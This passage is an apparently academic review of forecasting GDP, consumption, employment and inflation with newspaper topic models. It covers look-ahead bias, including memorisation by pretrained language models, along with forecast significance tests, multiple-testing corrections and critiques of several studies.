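Estimates of extreme quantiles depend on few observations. The first estimation sample that Adämmer and colleagues use covers 231 months, from June 1980 to August 1999. Only about 23 of those months fall below the 10% quantile and about 12 below the 5% quantile, and in a series such as employment most of them would come from the same one or two recessions. With up to 160 text predictors and 98 economic ones, and only about 12 months below the 5% quantile, strong shrinkage or a forest is necessary. A forecaster with only quarterly data would do better to stop at the 10% quantile.

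## Testing the forecast without information from the future

To test any of these models, a forecaster picks a past date, fits the model to the data available then, and compares its forecasts with what happened next. The test has look-ahead bias if the forecasts use any information from after that date. This mistake is easy to make with text, because the researcher has the whole archive and already knows which years ended in recession.

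*The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) defines the look-ahead component of a stock return forecast as the forecast minus the value that investors would have expected it to have, given what they knew at the time. This component causes bias when it is correlated with returns that investors could not have predicted. A leak of future information can therefore be harmless, but researchers rarely know in advance whether it is.

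### Where the future gets in

The most obvious way for future information to leak into a test is through a topic model fitted to the whole archive. *Does Overnight News Explain Overnight Returns?* (2025) builds one model from all its news between 1996 and 2020 and another from the news up to 2010. It then freezes the 2010 model's word probabilities and uses them to classify later articles. An investor in 2015 could have used only the 2010 model. A model fitted up to 2020 may have a topic for mortgage defaults only because newspapers covered them so heavily during the 2008 crisis, and it will give that topic some weight in articles from 2006.

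The vocabulary can leak information from the future even if the topics don't. Researchers usually drop words that are very rare in the archive. Kalamara, Turrell and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making text count* that "sub-prime" might pass such a filter on a complete archive but would be far less likely to on text from before 2007. They avoid this problem by choosing terms without consulting the newspapers they forecast with. Van Dijk and de Winter kept words that appear in at least 0.1% of their articles (about 580 articles), counted over the full period to January 2021, so "COVID" is on the list for every year. They argue that this does no harm, because a word that is absent from a period gets a negligible weight in it. That seems right for the years before 2020, but in March 2020 their model could already count a word that a real forecaster would have had to notice and add.

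Word lists for tone have the same problem. An index that searches for "dodd-frank" and "bank stress test" will pick up events around 2010 because somebody wrote the list afterwards. The solution is to use a list that predates the test period, or at least one that doesn't name particular events. Van Dijk and de Winter's list is based on one from 2011, but their tests begin in 2003. Words like "loss" were already negative in 2003, so the bias is probably small.

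Tests can avoid using later revisions to economic statistics by using vintages, which are the data as they stood at each forecast date. Adämmer et al. and Ellingsen et al. both did this with FRED-MD. When an old vintage lacked a series, Ellingsen et al. used the first later vintage that had it and removed the months not yet published at the forecast date. Van Dijk and de Winter instead downloaded all their indicators on a single day and removed the months not yet published at each forecast date. This pseudo real-time test accounts for publication delays but uses revised figures. Old newspapers aren't revised, so the test probably overstates the forecasting value of the economic statistics more than that of the topics.

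Researchers also have to choose which version of the target to score forecasts against. Ellingsen and colleagues used the latest GDP figures, then repeated the exercise with the first and second releases. Their main conclusions held, although news did relatively better at predicting the latest figures than the early ones.

Standardising a topic's share with its full-sample mean and standard deviation is a subtler leak. Suppose that up to the end of 2006 a recession topic averaged 1% of the newspaper with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that over the whole archive, including 2008, it averaged 1.5% with a standard deviation of 1 point. (These numbers are invented, like those in the other worked examples below.) A share of 2% in early 2007 is two standard deviations above the mean using the data available then, but only half a standard deviation above it using the full sample. Kalamara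 and colleagues recommend calculating the mean and standard deviation only from data up to each date. The leak doesn't change the forecast from an ordinary regression with a constant, because the constant and the topic's weight adjust to offset it. It matters for the LASSO, ridge regression and principal components, whose results depend on the scale of each predictor.

Misdated files can let a forecast use text that had not yet been published. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) found 28 files of Federal Reserve minutes labeled with the date of a conference call between meetings, which was 3 to 66 days before the Fed published them. The error affected two of their test dates. They removed the files and dated every document using the Fed's index.

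The last source of leakage is the researcher's knowledge of the results. Someone who picks the "important" topics, the number of topics or the first test month after seeing the scores has used information from the future, even if every file has the right date. Ferreira starts the test in August 2013 because a spike in interest rates in July would alone have decided the ranking of the models. Ferreira discloses this and gets very similar results from an earlier start with July left out. Researchers usually avoid this problem by making such choices on one period and reporting scores from a later one. Arunkumar and colleagues chose among six versions of their forecasting model on data from 2006 to 2011 and tested on 2012 to 2024, but they had already seen results for four of the six on the test years when they set the rule for choosing.

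### Frozen topics or re-estimated ones

A forecaster can keep later text out of the topics by estimating them once, on early text, or by estimating them again as new text arrives. Ellingsen and colleagues estimated theirs once, on news from 1985 to 1995, and used them to classify everything up to 2020. Later events could not have shaped those topics, but the model's vocabulary also lacks 25 years of new words, including "Brexit", Ferreira's example. The model would classify an article about Brexit by its older words, such as "trade" and "parliament", and a forecaster could not tell from the topic shares that anything new had happened.

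Re-estimating the topic model picks up the new words but changes what the topics mean. Topic 12 might be housing in March and oil in April. If the March equation gave housing a weight of −0.4, a forecaster who applied that weight to April's topic 12 would cut the growth forecast because of oil news. Kalamara and colleagues left topic models out of their comparison of text methods largely for this reason. They wanted only methods that a policy institution could re-estimate at every forecast date, and even a dynamic topic model doesn't guarantee that the same topics will reappear each time or that a researcher can link the old ones to the new.

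This is less of a problem for a forecaster who only wants a prediction. Ferreira re-estimates the topics every month, recalculates the shares of all past statements and refits the whole forecasting equation with every topic but one, so the weight on topic 12 always applies to the current version of that topic. But because the topics aren't stable, nobody can say that housing news has mattered more since 2015, or keep only the topics that make economic sense.

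Ferreira also tested frozen topics, which were estimated on statements up to December 2012 and then held fixed. Of 15 such topics, Ferreira kept the five about the economic situation and prospects. In forecasts three months ahead, these five raised the average log score for inflation by 0.032 over a model without text, while 15 re-estimated topics raised it by 0.046. For the excess bond premium, the part of corporate bond yields that default risk does not explain, the gain was 0.030 with the frozen topics and 0.016 with the re-estimated ones. Because the frozen version also dropped ten topics, the comparison doesn't show which design is better.

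Van Dijk and de Winter re-estimate their topic model every month, starting each fit from the previous month's word counts. Because the old counts only set the starting point, a long enough run of the sampler could drift away from them. A forecaster who wanted a firmer link between months could add the old counts to the word prior, where they would act like extra observed words in every draw.

Forecasts from the updated topics had mean squared errors between 97% and 102% of those from topics frozen after the first fifteen years of news, depending on the horizon. Freezing the topics seems to have barely reduced accuracy over two decades, which is surprising given how much the vocabulary changed. However, the comparison leaves out early 2009 and the pandemic quarters, when new words probably mattered most, and both versions use a word list drawn from the whole archive. A forecaster with enough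 computing time should run both designs, since a gain that appears in only one of them is fragile.

### Leaks through pretrained language models

LDA learns only from the researcher's archive, so dating the archive correctly is enough to keep out information from the future. BERTopic and tone scores from a language model rely on a model that others trained, usually on text written long after the articles in the test.

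*Transformer-based CoVaR* (2026) describes how information from the future could affect embeddings. If Google's embedding model was trained on accounts of the bank failures of 2008, it may give articles about different banks very similar numbers, even articles from years when the banks were operating normally. BERTopic could then group those articles before anyone had reason to connect the banks. As a check, the researchers hid the names of the eight banks they studied and recalculated their measure of systemic risk. The differences were small, with the largest, 9–12%, in late summer and autumn 2011. Hiding names only partly solves the problem, because the rest of an article can still identify the bank or the year.

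A language model can also assign articles to topics directly. In *Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock* (2026), a model sorts sudden stock-market moves into six economic categories using the news at the time. The researcher repeated the sorting with ChronoBERT, a model trained only on text from before a fixed date, and the two models agreed on about 75% of cases. The researcher took this as a sign of modest look-ahead bias. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the disagreement on the remaining cases comes from the first model's memory of later events and how much from other differences between the models.

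*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a more direct test. The researchers give the model a company and a date but no news, ask what happened next, and measure how readily it answers instead of abstaining. They then check whether its forecasts from news are more accurate in the cases where it answers. If they are, some of its apparent skill probably comes from memory.

The cleanest way to keep future information out of a test is to use models trained only on text from before a set date. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents a family of such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. When the researchers predicted stock returns with a version whose training text covered the test period, the Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk) was 3.65, against 3.20 for the versions whose training text ended before it. These models have about 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading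 commercial models, so a forecaster has to choose between a weaker model and one whose training text may include the outcome. Testing a stronger model only on events after its cutoff avoids this choice, but new data arrive slowly. A model whose training text ended in December 2025 had only four new US GDP figures to forecast by December 2026.

### A test on 429 Federal Reserve documents

In November 2026 Arunkumar and colleagues measured how much of a language model's skill at reading Fed documents comes from memory, and tested whether that memory improves a forecast. They used all 221 FOMC statements and 208 sets of minutes released between February 2000 and January 2026, cut to excerpts of at most 5,000 characters.

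To analyze documents without knowledge of later events, they used ChronoGPT, a 1.55-billion-parameter model with a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. For a document from 2021, for example, they used the version whose training text ended in December 2020. They compared ChronoGPT with seven open models released in 2024, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which processed every document regardless of its date. They also ran ChronoGPT's 2011, 2015, 2019 and 2024 versions on every document to separate the effect of the training cutoff from differences between kinds of model.

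In the first test, each model had to say, without any text, whether GDP growth was above or below 2% in each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024. The score is the AUC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one. Guessing should give 0.5. But the 2011 version of ChronoGPT scored 0.60 on the quarters after 2011, whose outcomes could not have been in its training data, because a habit of answering "above" for some kinds of date can match the economy by chance. A score of 0.6 therefore doesn't prove that a model remembers the outcomes, and each model needs to be compared with models that could not have seen them.

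The open models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, and six of the seven beat the dated ChronoGPT after correction for seven comparisons. They did best at telling strong years from weak ones. Within a single year they scored only 0.53 to 0.62, too close to chance to show recall of individual quarters. Their lead over ChronoGPT's 2024 version, whose training data could also have included nearly all the outcomes, was not statistically significant after the correction. A similar test on 74 interest-rate decisions failed because a model that could not have been trained on the answers scored 0.79.

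The researchers then tested the models in a real-time nowcast. Each model rated the latest document on five questions, such as how restrictive policy was and how large the inflation risk was. A ridge regression combined these ratings with eleven monthly indicators, using the data vintages available at the time. The test covers 150 monthly nowcasts of 50 quarters from 2012 to 2024, excluding the second and third quarters of 2020. The last column below shows the reduction in RMSE compared with the dated ChronoGPT. A positive number would be the gain in accuracy from knowing the future.

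| Model | Score from the date alone (AUC) | GDP nowcast RMSE | Gain over dated ChronoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, dated version for each document | 0.48 | 1.962 | – |
| ChronoGPT, 2011 version | 0.64 | 1.951 | 0.6% |
| ChronoGPT, 2024 version | 0.64 | 1.895 | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.66 | 1.935 | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.79 | 1.895 | 3.4% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.83 | 1.914 | 2.4% |
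| No text | – | 1.913 | – |

The seven open models and ChronoGPT's 2024 version produced gains of −0.9% to 3.4%, none of them statistically significant. All eight gains are negative if 2021 is left out, and none is negative if 2020 is left out. For consumer prices, the gains ranged from −4.2% to 0.9%.

This result does not show that memory is harmless. With so few quarters, the test would reliably detect only a gain of 8.8% to 13.1%, so a real advantage of 3% would go unnoticed. The nowcast was also poorly suited to revealing an advantage, since even without text it did slightly worse than the average of past growth (an RMSE of 1.913 against 1.890). Daily stock returns provide far more observations, which may be why the DatedGPT researchers could measure an advantage from memory there. The open models in the study are also small and two years old, and Arunkumar and colleagues cite evidence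 that larger models memorise more. Telling a model to ignore what it knows is not enough, since earlier work they cite found that this still left a 52% gap to true ignorance.

One recommended test for memorization is to ask a model questions that contain only a date and compare its answers with those of models that could not have seen the answers in training. A forecaster who uses BERTopic or a language model for tone can run this test before building any predictors.

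### Is the gain larger than chance?

An out-of-sample test needs a rule for how much of the past each forecast uses. Ellingsen and colleagues use an expanding window, which keeps all earlier data, so their estimation sample grows from 44 quarters to about 140. A rolling window has a fixed length and drops the oldest quarter whenever it adds a new one. Kalamara and colleagues use rolling windows, which let forecasts adapt faster when the economy changes but leave fewer data for estimating the weights. When Ellingsen and colleagues tried rolling windows, accuracy fell slightly and the comparison between news and statistics had the same result.

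The Diebold–Mariano test is the standard way to compare two sets of forecasts. For each period, subtract one model's squared error from the other's, then divide the average difference by its standard error:

DM = average difference / standard error of the average difference

Suppose that topics reduce the squared error by 0.2 on average and that the reduction has a standard deviation of 1 across quarters. Over 40 independent quarters, the standard error of the average is 1/√40 = 0.158. The test statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error, is then 1.26, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Over 100 quarters, the same average reduction gives 2.0, which is significant. Van Dijk and de Winter use a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement and requires 1.64. When forecasts overlap, as with three nowcasts of the same quarter,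 their errors are correlated, and the standard error has to account for this.

The usual test of equal forecast accuracy is too strict when one model contains the other, as when a forecaster adds topics to an autoregression. If the topics are useless, their true weights are zero, but estimating those weights adds noise that makes the larger model's forecasts worse. The Clark–West test corrects for this noise. It tests whether the topics contain any information about the target, so a model can pass it without forecasting more accurately in practice.

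The Giacomini–White test compares whole forecasting methods, including the noise from estimating them on a short sample. Its conditional version also tests whether information available today can predict which method will do better next time. Ferreira uses both versions and turns the test into a rule for choosing a model each month. The theory assumes a rolling window of fixed length, but Ferreira's window expands, so Ferreira treats the p-values as only indicative.

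Each of these tests reduces the record to one number, which a crisis can dominate. A cumulative error plot shows the running total of the differences in squared error. Suppose that topics reduce the squared error by 0.1 in each of 20 quarters and then increase it by 3 in the next. Squared error rises by 1 in total, so the topics made the forecasts worse on average. The plot shows the 20 small gains and the one large loss, so a reader can judge whether such a loss is likely to happen again. The meaning of a rising line varies between plots. In Ellingsen and colleagues' version, it means that forecasts from economic statistics are more accurate than those from news.

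### The cost of searching

A useless predictor passes a test at the 5% level one time in twenty. Among 80 independent topics that predict nothing, an average of 80 × 0.05 = 4 will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰ = 98%. A researcher who tests 80 topics and reports only the four that passed could be reporting noise. Real topics are correlated, which doesn't change the average of four but tends to make false positives occur together, so one archive might produce none and another a dozen.

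The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 80 topics each needs a p-value of no more than 0.05/80 = 0.000625. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 80, the next by 79 and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. If the two smallest are 0.0004 and 0.0007, the first becomes 0.032 and passes, and the second becomes 0.055 and fails. Arunkumar and colleagues found that one open model's readings improved the GDP nowcast with a p-value of 0.047, but they had run 26 such tests, and after Holm's correction the smallest p-value was 1.00.

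The number of tests is often larger than the number of topics. Ferreira's main results cover ten choices for the number of topics, four targets and two horizons, which makes 80 comparisons. In 29 of them the unconditional p-value is below 0.05, far more than the four expected by chance. But ten of the 29 are for inflation three months ahead, where all ten models forecast the same months from the same statements, so they are closer to one result than to ten.

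### A checklist for published results

- Does the text that determined the vocabulary and the topics end before the first forecast?
- Did the researchers date every document by its release, and use vintages of the economic data?
- Did they choose the number of topics, the labels, the word lists and the test period before seeing the scores?
- If they used a pretrained language model, when does its training text end, and did they test what it knows from the date alone?
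- Do the topics beat a good numerical model or a survey of professionals, or only an autoregression?
- Does the gain survive without 2008–09 and 2020–21?
- How many topics, targets, horizons and versions did they try, and did they correct for that number?
- If they found no significant gain, how large a gain could their test have detected?

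## Forecasting output, spending and inflation with news topics

Most of the evidence on news topics and the wider economy comes from five studies, four of which include out-of-sample tests. *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (Ayivodji, Briand and colleagues, 2026), the newest, is a Canadian study that forecasts growth and inflation from newspaper coverage of monetary policy.

| Study | Text | Topics | Targets | Test period | Compared with |
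|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellingsen and colleagues | 22.5 million Dow Jones articles | 80, frozen after 1995 | US GDP, consumption, investment | 1996 to early 2020 | FRED-MD, autoregression, survey of professionals |
| Bybee and colleagues | 763,887 *Wall Street Journal* articles | 180, fitted on the full archive | US output, employment, share prices | No forecast test in the 2021 version | Share prices, interest rates, uncertainty measures |
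| Adämmer and colleagues | 793,013 articles from two US newspapers | 80, frozen after August 1999 | US employment, output, inflation, consumer sentiment | August 1999 to December 2021 | FRED-MD, autoregression |
| van Dijk and de Winter | 582,981 articles from *Het Financieele Dagblad* | 4, 16 or 64, refitted monthly | Dutch GDP | 2003 to 2020 | Factor model with 70 indicators |
| Ayivodji and colleagues | Over 50,000 Canadian articles | 20 | Canadian GDP and consumer prices | 2003 to 2023 | Random walk |

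### Spending, investment and GDP

Ellingsen and colleagues made the most direct comparison between text and statistics. They applied the same three methods (the LASSO, principal components and a random forest) separately to the news topics and to FRED-MD. At the end of each month of the current quarter, they forecast that quarter and the next two. This gives nine comparisons for each target, each between the best news forecast and the best FRED-MD forecast.

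For consumption, forecasts based on news topics had smaller errors than those based on FRED-MD in seven of nine comparisons, and most of those differences were significant at the 10% level. For investment, the FRED-MD forecasts had smaller errors in all nine. For GDP, the news forecasts tended to have slightly smaller errors, but the differences were not significant.

The two consumption forecasts where news did worse were probably the nowcasts made at the end of the second and third months. FRED-MD includes monthly consumer spending, which appears about a month late, so by then a forecaster has part of the quarterly figure. With FRED-MD, the LASSO's error for current-quarter consumption fell by about 20% between the end of the first month and the end of the third, while the news forecasts hardly improved. News had its largest advantage in forecasting consumption one quarter ahead, when no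 spending data for the target quarter exist yet.

Choosing the best of three methods after seeing the results makes both the news forecasts and the forecasts they are compared with look better than they should. The bias may be larger for news, because the news forecasts varied more from method to method. But the random forest was the best news method in 85% of cases, so a forecaster would probably have settled on it fairly soon.

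To avoid hindsight, Ellingsen and colleagues also combined all six forecasts using weights based only on past errors. In forecasts made at the end of a quarter's first month from 2002 to early 2020, the news forecasts received over 70% of the weight for consumption and over 50% for GDP for most of the period. The best investment forecasts tended to come from FRED-MD alone, but the news forecasts still received over 20% of the weight for investment one or two quarters ahead.

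The next table shows how much the results for news forecasts depend on the benchmark. Each cell gives the range of the nine relative RMSEs for the best news forecast, and a value below one means that the news forecast beat the benchmark.

| Target | Against an autoregression | Against constant growth | Against the professional survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 0.86–0.94 | 0.46–0.88 | 1.09–1.20 |
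| Investment | 0.88–1.05 | 0.69–0.84 | 1.38–1.54 |
| GDP | 0.93–1.00 | 0.61–0.89 | 1.13–1.39 |

For consumption, all nine gains over the autoregression were significant. This is a good result because the news models did not use past consumption, the autoregression's only input. None of the gains for GDP or investment was significant. For GDP, an autoregression on the last few figures did about as well as models using 80 topics from 22.5 million articles.

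The gains in the constant-growth column look much larger, but they need careful interpretation. The largest gain for consumption, 0.46, was not significant, while a gain of 0.80 was. When a very large average gain is not significant, it usually comes from one or two quarters in which the benchmark was badly wrong.

### Against the professionals

The Survey of Professional Forecasters beat the news forecasts in all 27 comparisons. Its lead was significant in all nine for investment, seven for GDP and one for consumption. In the consumption nowcasts made at the end of a quarter's second month, nearly all of the survey's lead came from the Great Recession. Ellingsen and colleagues attribute this to judgement, because people can change their minds quickly when something unusual happens, while a model's forecast reflects averages over many years.

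The best forecasts from FRED-MD lost to the survey in much the same way, so this isn't a particular weakness of text.

Averaging the survey with a less accurate forecast can still improve on the survey alone, because some of the errors may cancel. Ellingsen and colleagues compared news forecasts with the survey but did not combine them, so their results don't show whether a forecaster who already has the survey should pay for a news archive.

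### The recession topic

Bybee and colleagues asked how much of the economy they could reconstruct from one newspaper. For each economic series, they used a LASSO to choose exactly five of their 180 topics to match its movements in the same month. They then repeated this, estimating the weights only on earlier years and applying them to the following year's topics.

| Monthly series | Variation matched, all years | Variation matched, later years with earlier weights |
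|---|---|---|
| Industrial production growth | 21% | 6% |
| Employment growth | 59% | 48% |
| Stock market returns | 25% | 18% |
| Stock market volatility | 63% | 44% |

These are same-month matches, like the one for leveraged buyouts. Even the last column does not measure a forecast, because its topics do not come from the past, although its weights do.

The topics still fit returns unusually well. When the same procedure used 101 economic indicators from FRED-MD instead of topics, it accounted for only 9% of the variation in returns, or 17% with interest rates and exchange rates added. Bybee and colleagues think that newspapers, like share prices, reflect what people expect of the economy. Some of the fit must also come from journalists describing the market, because the five topics for returns include "record high" and "options/VIX" (the VIX is an index of expected share-price swings).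 Of the five, only "recession" and "problems" had significant weights.

The topics also contain information from after the forecast dates, because Bybee and colleagues estimated them once on the whole archive from 1984 to 2017. This matters most for subjects that were rare until the later years, such as the European debt crisis. It probably matters less for the recession topic, which was active throughout the period, although the heavy coverage of 2008 must have influenced which words it contains.

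To test whether news leads the economy, they put recession coverage into a monthly vector autoregression (VAR) with share prices, the Fed's interest rate, employment and industrial production. In the 2021 version, a jump in coverage from its 5th to its 95th percentile was followed by a fall of up to 1.99% in industrial production after 17 months and up to 0.92% in employment after 20 months. An equivalent jump in a well-known newspaper-based index of economic policy uncertainty was followed by falls of 0.98% in industrial production and 0.34% in employment.

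The estimated fall in industrial production depends on which variable the VAR allows to move first within a month. The fall is 1.99% when recession coverage comes first, because the VAR then attributes to coverage all the movement it shares with that month's share prices. Putting coverage last attributes the shared movement to the other variables and reduces the fall to 1.25%. The smaller figure is the better guide for a forecaster who already has the month's other data, and it is still clearly different from zero.

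The 2020 draft reported a 1.7% fall after one year for a rise of only one standard deviation in coverage. In a normally distributed series, the 5th and 95th percentiles are about 3.3 standard deviations apart. Unless the two drafts measured the jump differently in some other way, the effect per standard deviation was much smaller in the later draft.

Bybee and colleagues had good reason to pick the recession topic. They ran a penalised regression with all 180 topics, the policy uncertainty index, the VIX and a survey of consumer sentiment as candidate predictors, and it kept only the recession topic at the penalty selected by cross-validation. But cross-validation tests each part of the sample with weights estimated on the rest, including later years, so somebody building the model in 1995 could not have chosen the topic this way.

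They also listed seven of the largest monthly drops in expected output that came from recession coverage. Four came during the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09. The other three, in November 1987, September 2015 and February 2016, came outside US recessions, though manufacturing was weak in the last two. Falling share prices prompted the coverage in 1987 and 2015, and a forecaster who relied on it would have been too pessimistic about the economy as a whole.

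The closest thing to a return forecast in the 2021 version also comes from the VAR. After a jump in recession coverage, share prices fell by about 5% immediately and were down about 7% within a year. If that pattern held, the further fall of two percentage points would have been predictable. When share prices are ordered first in the VAR, the total fall over 18 months is only 2.4% and borderline insignificant. The 2024 abstract's claim that attention forecasts returns needs a more direct test that uses one month's topics to predict a later month's return.

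### Bad outcomes

News may be most useful for warning of unusually bad results, and a central forecast can miss this. Adämmer and colleagues tested this with quantile forecasts of four monthly US series, comparing three sets of predictors: FRED-MD alone, FRED-MD with topics, and FRED-MD with both plain and tone-adjusted topics.

Adding topics improved forecasts of the extremes much more than forecasts of the middle of the distribution. With ridge shrinkage and all the predictors, nowcasts beat an autoregression for the low quantiles of employment and industrial production, and for both the low and high quantiles of inflation and consumer sentiment. The one-month-ahead forecasts beat it for the low quantiles of industrial production and the high quantiles of inflation and employment. The clearest improvement from text was in forecasts of very low consumer sentiment.

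The formal evidence that text helps is weaker than the charts suggest. The significance tests compare each forecast with the autoregression, so they test whether the 98 indicators and 160 text series are useful together, but not whether adding topics to FRED-MD improves the forecasts. There are also 504 comparisons (four targets, seven quantiles, two horizons, three sets of predictors and three kinds of shrinkage). If each test were exact and no forecast were better than the benchmark, about 50 would pass at the 10% level by chance. The best evidence for text is that it did little harm where it did not help, which is unusual after adding 160 noisy series to a regression.

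Random forests and Gaussian processes forecast the extremes better than ridge, and the topics helped them less. Adämmer and colleagues suggest that text may partly make up for what a linear model cannot represent. For example, a linear model cannot represent that falling house prices matter more once credit is tight, but a topic about financial trouble rises in those months. A forecaster with a flexible model of the economic indicators should therefore expect a smaller gain from buying news. At horizons of six and twelve months, however, text seemed to help even more, especially with the non-linear methods.

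Most of the topics that helped the forecasts were sensible. Housing topics helped to predict inflation, and a topic with the words "job", "work" and "unemployment" helped to predict employment. A topic whose main words are "food", "disease", "meat" and "animal" also ranked highly for employment and industrial production. Its word probabilities date from 1999 and do not include "COVID", so articles about the pandemic were probably assigned to it because they mention disease. If so, its estimated link to employment comes largely from 2020, and a future outbreak in cattle could produce a false alarm.

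Ellingsen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about tone. Adjusting their topics for tone made their consumption forecasts worse and hardly changed the others. They suggest that their tone measure was too simple, and it was cruder than the one Adämmer and colleagues used. The two teams also forecast different things, and tone may matter more for the risk of a slump than for average growth.

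### Three quarters of Dutch GDP

For the Netherlands, van Dijk and de Winter added tone-adjusted topics to the kind of factor model that many central banks use. In their 2023 version, they forecast each quarter's GDP growth eight times, once a month, starting three months before the quarter began and ending about two weeks before the official figure came out. A forecast made after the quarter ends but before the official figure is out is called a backcast.

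The table gives the RMSE relative to the same model without news, for 69 quarters up to the third quarter of 2020. The last column gives the error of the model without news, in percentage points.

| Forecast | 4 topics | 16 topics | 64 topics | Error without news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month before the quarter | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.58 |
| First month of the quarter | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
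| Third month of the quarter | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| First month after the quarter | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Second month after the quarter | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

Adding 16 news topics reduced the error by 5% to 14% in the last three forecasts, and all three reductions were significant at the 10% level. It did not improve the earlier forecasts. Using 64 topics mostly made the forecasts worse, perhaps because so many noisy series moved the factors away from the economic indicators.

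Van Dijk and de Winter then left out three quarters with extreme changes in GDP (2009Q1, 2020Q2 and 2020Q3). The error of the third-month nowcast without news fell from 1.31 to 0.55, so those three quarters, out of 69, account for about 83% of the squared error in the full sample. The gains with 16 topics disappeared, with relative errors between 0.97 and 1.01. The 64 topics now did better than the 16 in the later forecasts, with relative errors of 0.93 to 0.96 for the last three, but those gains were not significant.

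So whether news helps and how many topics to use both depend on the three quarters. The significance marks for the shorter sample are unreliable because they look like a copying mistake. They match those for the full sample in every cell, and one is attached to a relative error of 1.01, although a one-sided test for improvement can't favour a forecast that did worse.

The paper concludes that news is most valuable in a crisis, when policymakers most need a good forecast. This is a fair reading of the results, but the sample contains only two crises. They had very different causes, and the news covered the second from the start, so the results are little evidence of how the model would do in a third.

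### Canada and the random walk

The gains in the Canadian study look much larger. Ayivodji and colleagues fitted 20 topics to articles about monetary policy and split each by tense, tone and uncertainty, which gave 244 predictors in all. They estimated penalised regressions, tree-based methods and neural networks on data from 1982 to 2002, then forecast 2003 to 2023 with a rolling window. The table shows the relative RMSE of the average of all their models, using topics adjusted for tone and tense.

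| Quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| GDP growth | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

These ratios compare the models with a random walk. The target is a growth rate, so this presumably means the no-change forecast for growth. That is a very weak benchmark for GDP. Suppose that growth varies around a fixed average with variance σ² and that one quarter says nothing about another. Someone who always predicts the average has a mean squared error of σ². The no-change forecast misses by the difference between two unrelated quarters, so its mean squared error is 2σ². The relative RMSE of the person who predicts the average is then

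√(σ² / 2σ²) = 1/√2 = 0.71

The Canadian figures for GDP range from 0.66 to 0.73, but always predicting average growth, without any news data, might have scored about the same. The pandemic makes the no-change benchmark even worse, because it misses the collapse of spring 2020 and then predicts another collapse for the summer, when the economy was recovering.

The benchmark could also explain why the gains for inflation are largest at two and six quarters and nearly vanish at four. If growth rates h quarters apart have a correlation of ρ, a forecast that always predicts the average has a relative RMSE of 1/√(2(1 − ρ)). Consumer prices tend to rise faster in some seasons than in others, so unless the data are seasonally adjusted, inflation resembles its value four quarters earlier and differs from its value two quarters earlier. With ρ = 0.4 at four quarters the ratio is 0.91, and with ρ =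 −0.3 at two quarters it is 0.62. These correlations are hypothetical, but a seasonal series would produce the same ups and downs as the Canadian table even if the forecasts used no text.

The models also include past values of the target, so some of the gain over the random walk must come from those. Ayivodji and colleagues list an autoregression as a second benchmark but report their ratios against the random walk. A decisive test would run the same methods on the target's past alone, then on Canadian economic indicators, and then on either of these with the topics added. Until someone runs this test, the safest guess is that most of the GDP gain would disappear. Ellingsen and colleagues had relative errors as low as 0.61 for US GDP against constant growth, but their advantage over an autoregression was at most 7%. Kalamara and colleagues, who used British newspapers and text methods other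 than topic models, also found smaller gains over a factor model than over an autoregression.

Look-ahead bias is a smaller but real concern. The Canadian team kept scores from large generative models out of the forecasts because those models had learned from text up to 2023 or 2024. They regard FinBERT, a smaller model that classifies the tone of financial sentences, as largely safe. But its underlying model learned from text up to October 2018 and the test starts in 2003, so about three-quarters of the test quarters fall before the end of its training text. This probably helps FinBERT little, since it only labels single sentences as positive, negative or neutral. In the two American contests, the topics come only from articles published before the test, but the Canadian team does not state that this is true of its 20 topics.

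In the Canadian paper, adding only tense to the topics improved the forecasts very little, while adding tone or uncertainty as well improved them more. This comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on the random walk. Measures of uncertainty about particular subjects, such as the stock market or housing, were often among the most important predictors.

### Which forecasts gain, and why

News improves forecasts of household spending and mood the most. Ellingsen and colleagues would expect this if news is close to what households know when they decide what to spend. Company managers base investment decisions on information, such as order books, that statistics capture better than newspapers do. Adämmer and colleagues' finding that news clearly improves forecasts of very low consumer sentiment fits this explanation.

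In Canada, Ayivodji and colleagues found that when the tone of monetary-policy coverage was one standard deviation more positive, households' expectations of inflation and wage growth were about 0.13 to 0.27 percentage points higher, after controlling for their expectations a quarter earlier. The result is based on only 36 quarters, which include the inflation of 2021–22. Newspapers and households may both have been reacting to shop prices.

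The studies disagree about the horizons at which news helps most. In the United States, news did best early in the quarter and one or two quarters ahead, and Ellingsen and colleagues cite another team's similar evidence for industrial production. In the Netherlands, news helped only in the last three forecasts before the official figure. The most likely reason is that van Dijk and de Winter used a six-month moving average to smooth each topic's erratic daily figures. When they made their first nowcast for the second quarter of 2020, on 1 April, that average contained only a few weeks of pandemic news and more than four months of ordinary news. By 1 June it contained far more pandemic news. The smoothing loses some of the speed that makes news attractive, and a monthly average with a separate weight for each month might have responded sooner.

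Newspapers could not have helped with the earliest Dutch forecasts of the pandemic quarters, because they had published almost nothing about the virus by 1 January 2020. The American test ends in the first quarter of 2020, so it includes the start of the pandemic but not the collapse that followed.

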